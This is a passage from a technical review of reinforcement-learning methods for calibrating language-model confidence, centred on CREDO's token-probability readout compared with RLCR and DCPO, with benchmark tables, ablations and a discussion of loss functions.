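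### Reading confidence instead of sampling it

Several of these problems arise because the model writes its confidence as text. The training algorithm can score only the number the model sampled, and has to estimate from rewards whether a different number would have been better.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* removes the sampling. Its method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high and one for low confidence. After the answer and a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, the model reaches a fixed slot. The program looks at the probabilities the model gives to the two tokens there and computes

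q = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low)).

The trainer reduces the squared distance between q and the same mixed target that DCPO uses. Because q varies continuously with the model's weights, the trainer can calculate directly how to change them, without waiting for the model to sample a better value. GRPO's division does not affect this part of the update.

Reinforcement learning still trains the text, crediting the answer tokens for correctness and the analysis tokens when q ends up near its target. CREDO also gives more weight to confident errors and to correct answers given with low confidence.

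The table gives averages over three runs of Qwen3-8B for each method, on seven mathematics sets and four programming sets.

| Method | Mathematics: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | Programming: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 68.2%, 0.159, 0.83 | 55.3%, 0.075, 0.82 |
| DCPO | 72.2%, 0.217, 0.85 | 57.6%, 0.153, 0.78 |
| CREDO | 75.2%, 0.103, 0.93 | 60.0%, 0.064, 0.85 |

CREDO also gives users finer control over which answers to accept. On the mathematics sets, its confidences provided 372 distinct thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR and 22 for DCPO.

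In a single-run comparison on mathematics, keeping the two tokens but training them only through rewards raised the ECE from 0.094 to 0.262, which indicates that reading the confidence is of little use without the direct update. When the finished RLCR model's confidence was averaged from its digit probabilities instead of sampled as a number, its AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85 over three runs but its ECE stayed at 0.16, so sampling noise was a small part of RLCR's error. The gain in accuracy came mostly from the extra weight on surprising results. Removing that weight in a single run lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 72.1%, close to DCPO's 71.5% in the corresponding run.

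The mixed target's drawback is that the best q no longer equals p, the answer's own chance of being right. The paper shows that with groups of eight, the best q is 0.56 times p plus 0.44 times the model's accuracy on the question. An answer with p = 0.9 on a question that the model gets right half the time should therefore get 0.725. Using only the answer's own grade would make q = p optimal. In single runs, using only that grade changed the ECE from 0.094 to 0.101 on mathematics and from 0.052 to 0.034 on programming, so the steadier mixed target did not consistently improve calibration.

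The squared distance is also a questionable choice once the trainer can calculate the update directly. Its slope with respect to the difference between the two tokens' scores contains the factor q(1 − q), which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain. For a wrong answer with q = 0.99 and a target of 0, the slope is 0.02, compared with 0.99 for the logarithmic loss, which would correct the error much faster. The logarithmic loss would not restore the reward for refusing, because the answer tokens receive no credit from it.

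A simpler design trains the model for correctness alone and adds a small separate predictor that estimates whether each answer is right. In a single run on mathematics, such a predictor, trained with a logarithmic loss at the same slot, had an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.90, with accuracy at 70.2%. It was better calibrated than RLCR, and its confidence cannot distort the answers through the reward.

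How well a separate predictor works depends heavily on its input. Ma and colleagues trained one on only the probabilities of the tokens in the response, and its ECE of 0.27 and AUROC of 0.58 were far worse than RLCR's in their tests. A separate predictor also cannot improve the answers, but learning to examine an answer seems to help the model find it. In CREDO, removing the written analysis of uncertainty reduced accuracy on mathematics from 75.3% to 70.9%.

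Both designs lose the convenience of having confidence written as a number in the text. CREDO's model writes only a token for high or low, and the numerical confidence has to be read from the probabilities behind that token. Anyone running the model can read them, but chat users see the number only if the provider shows it.
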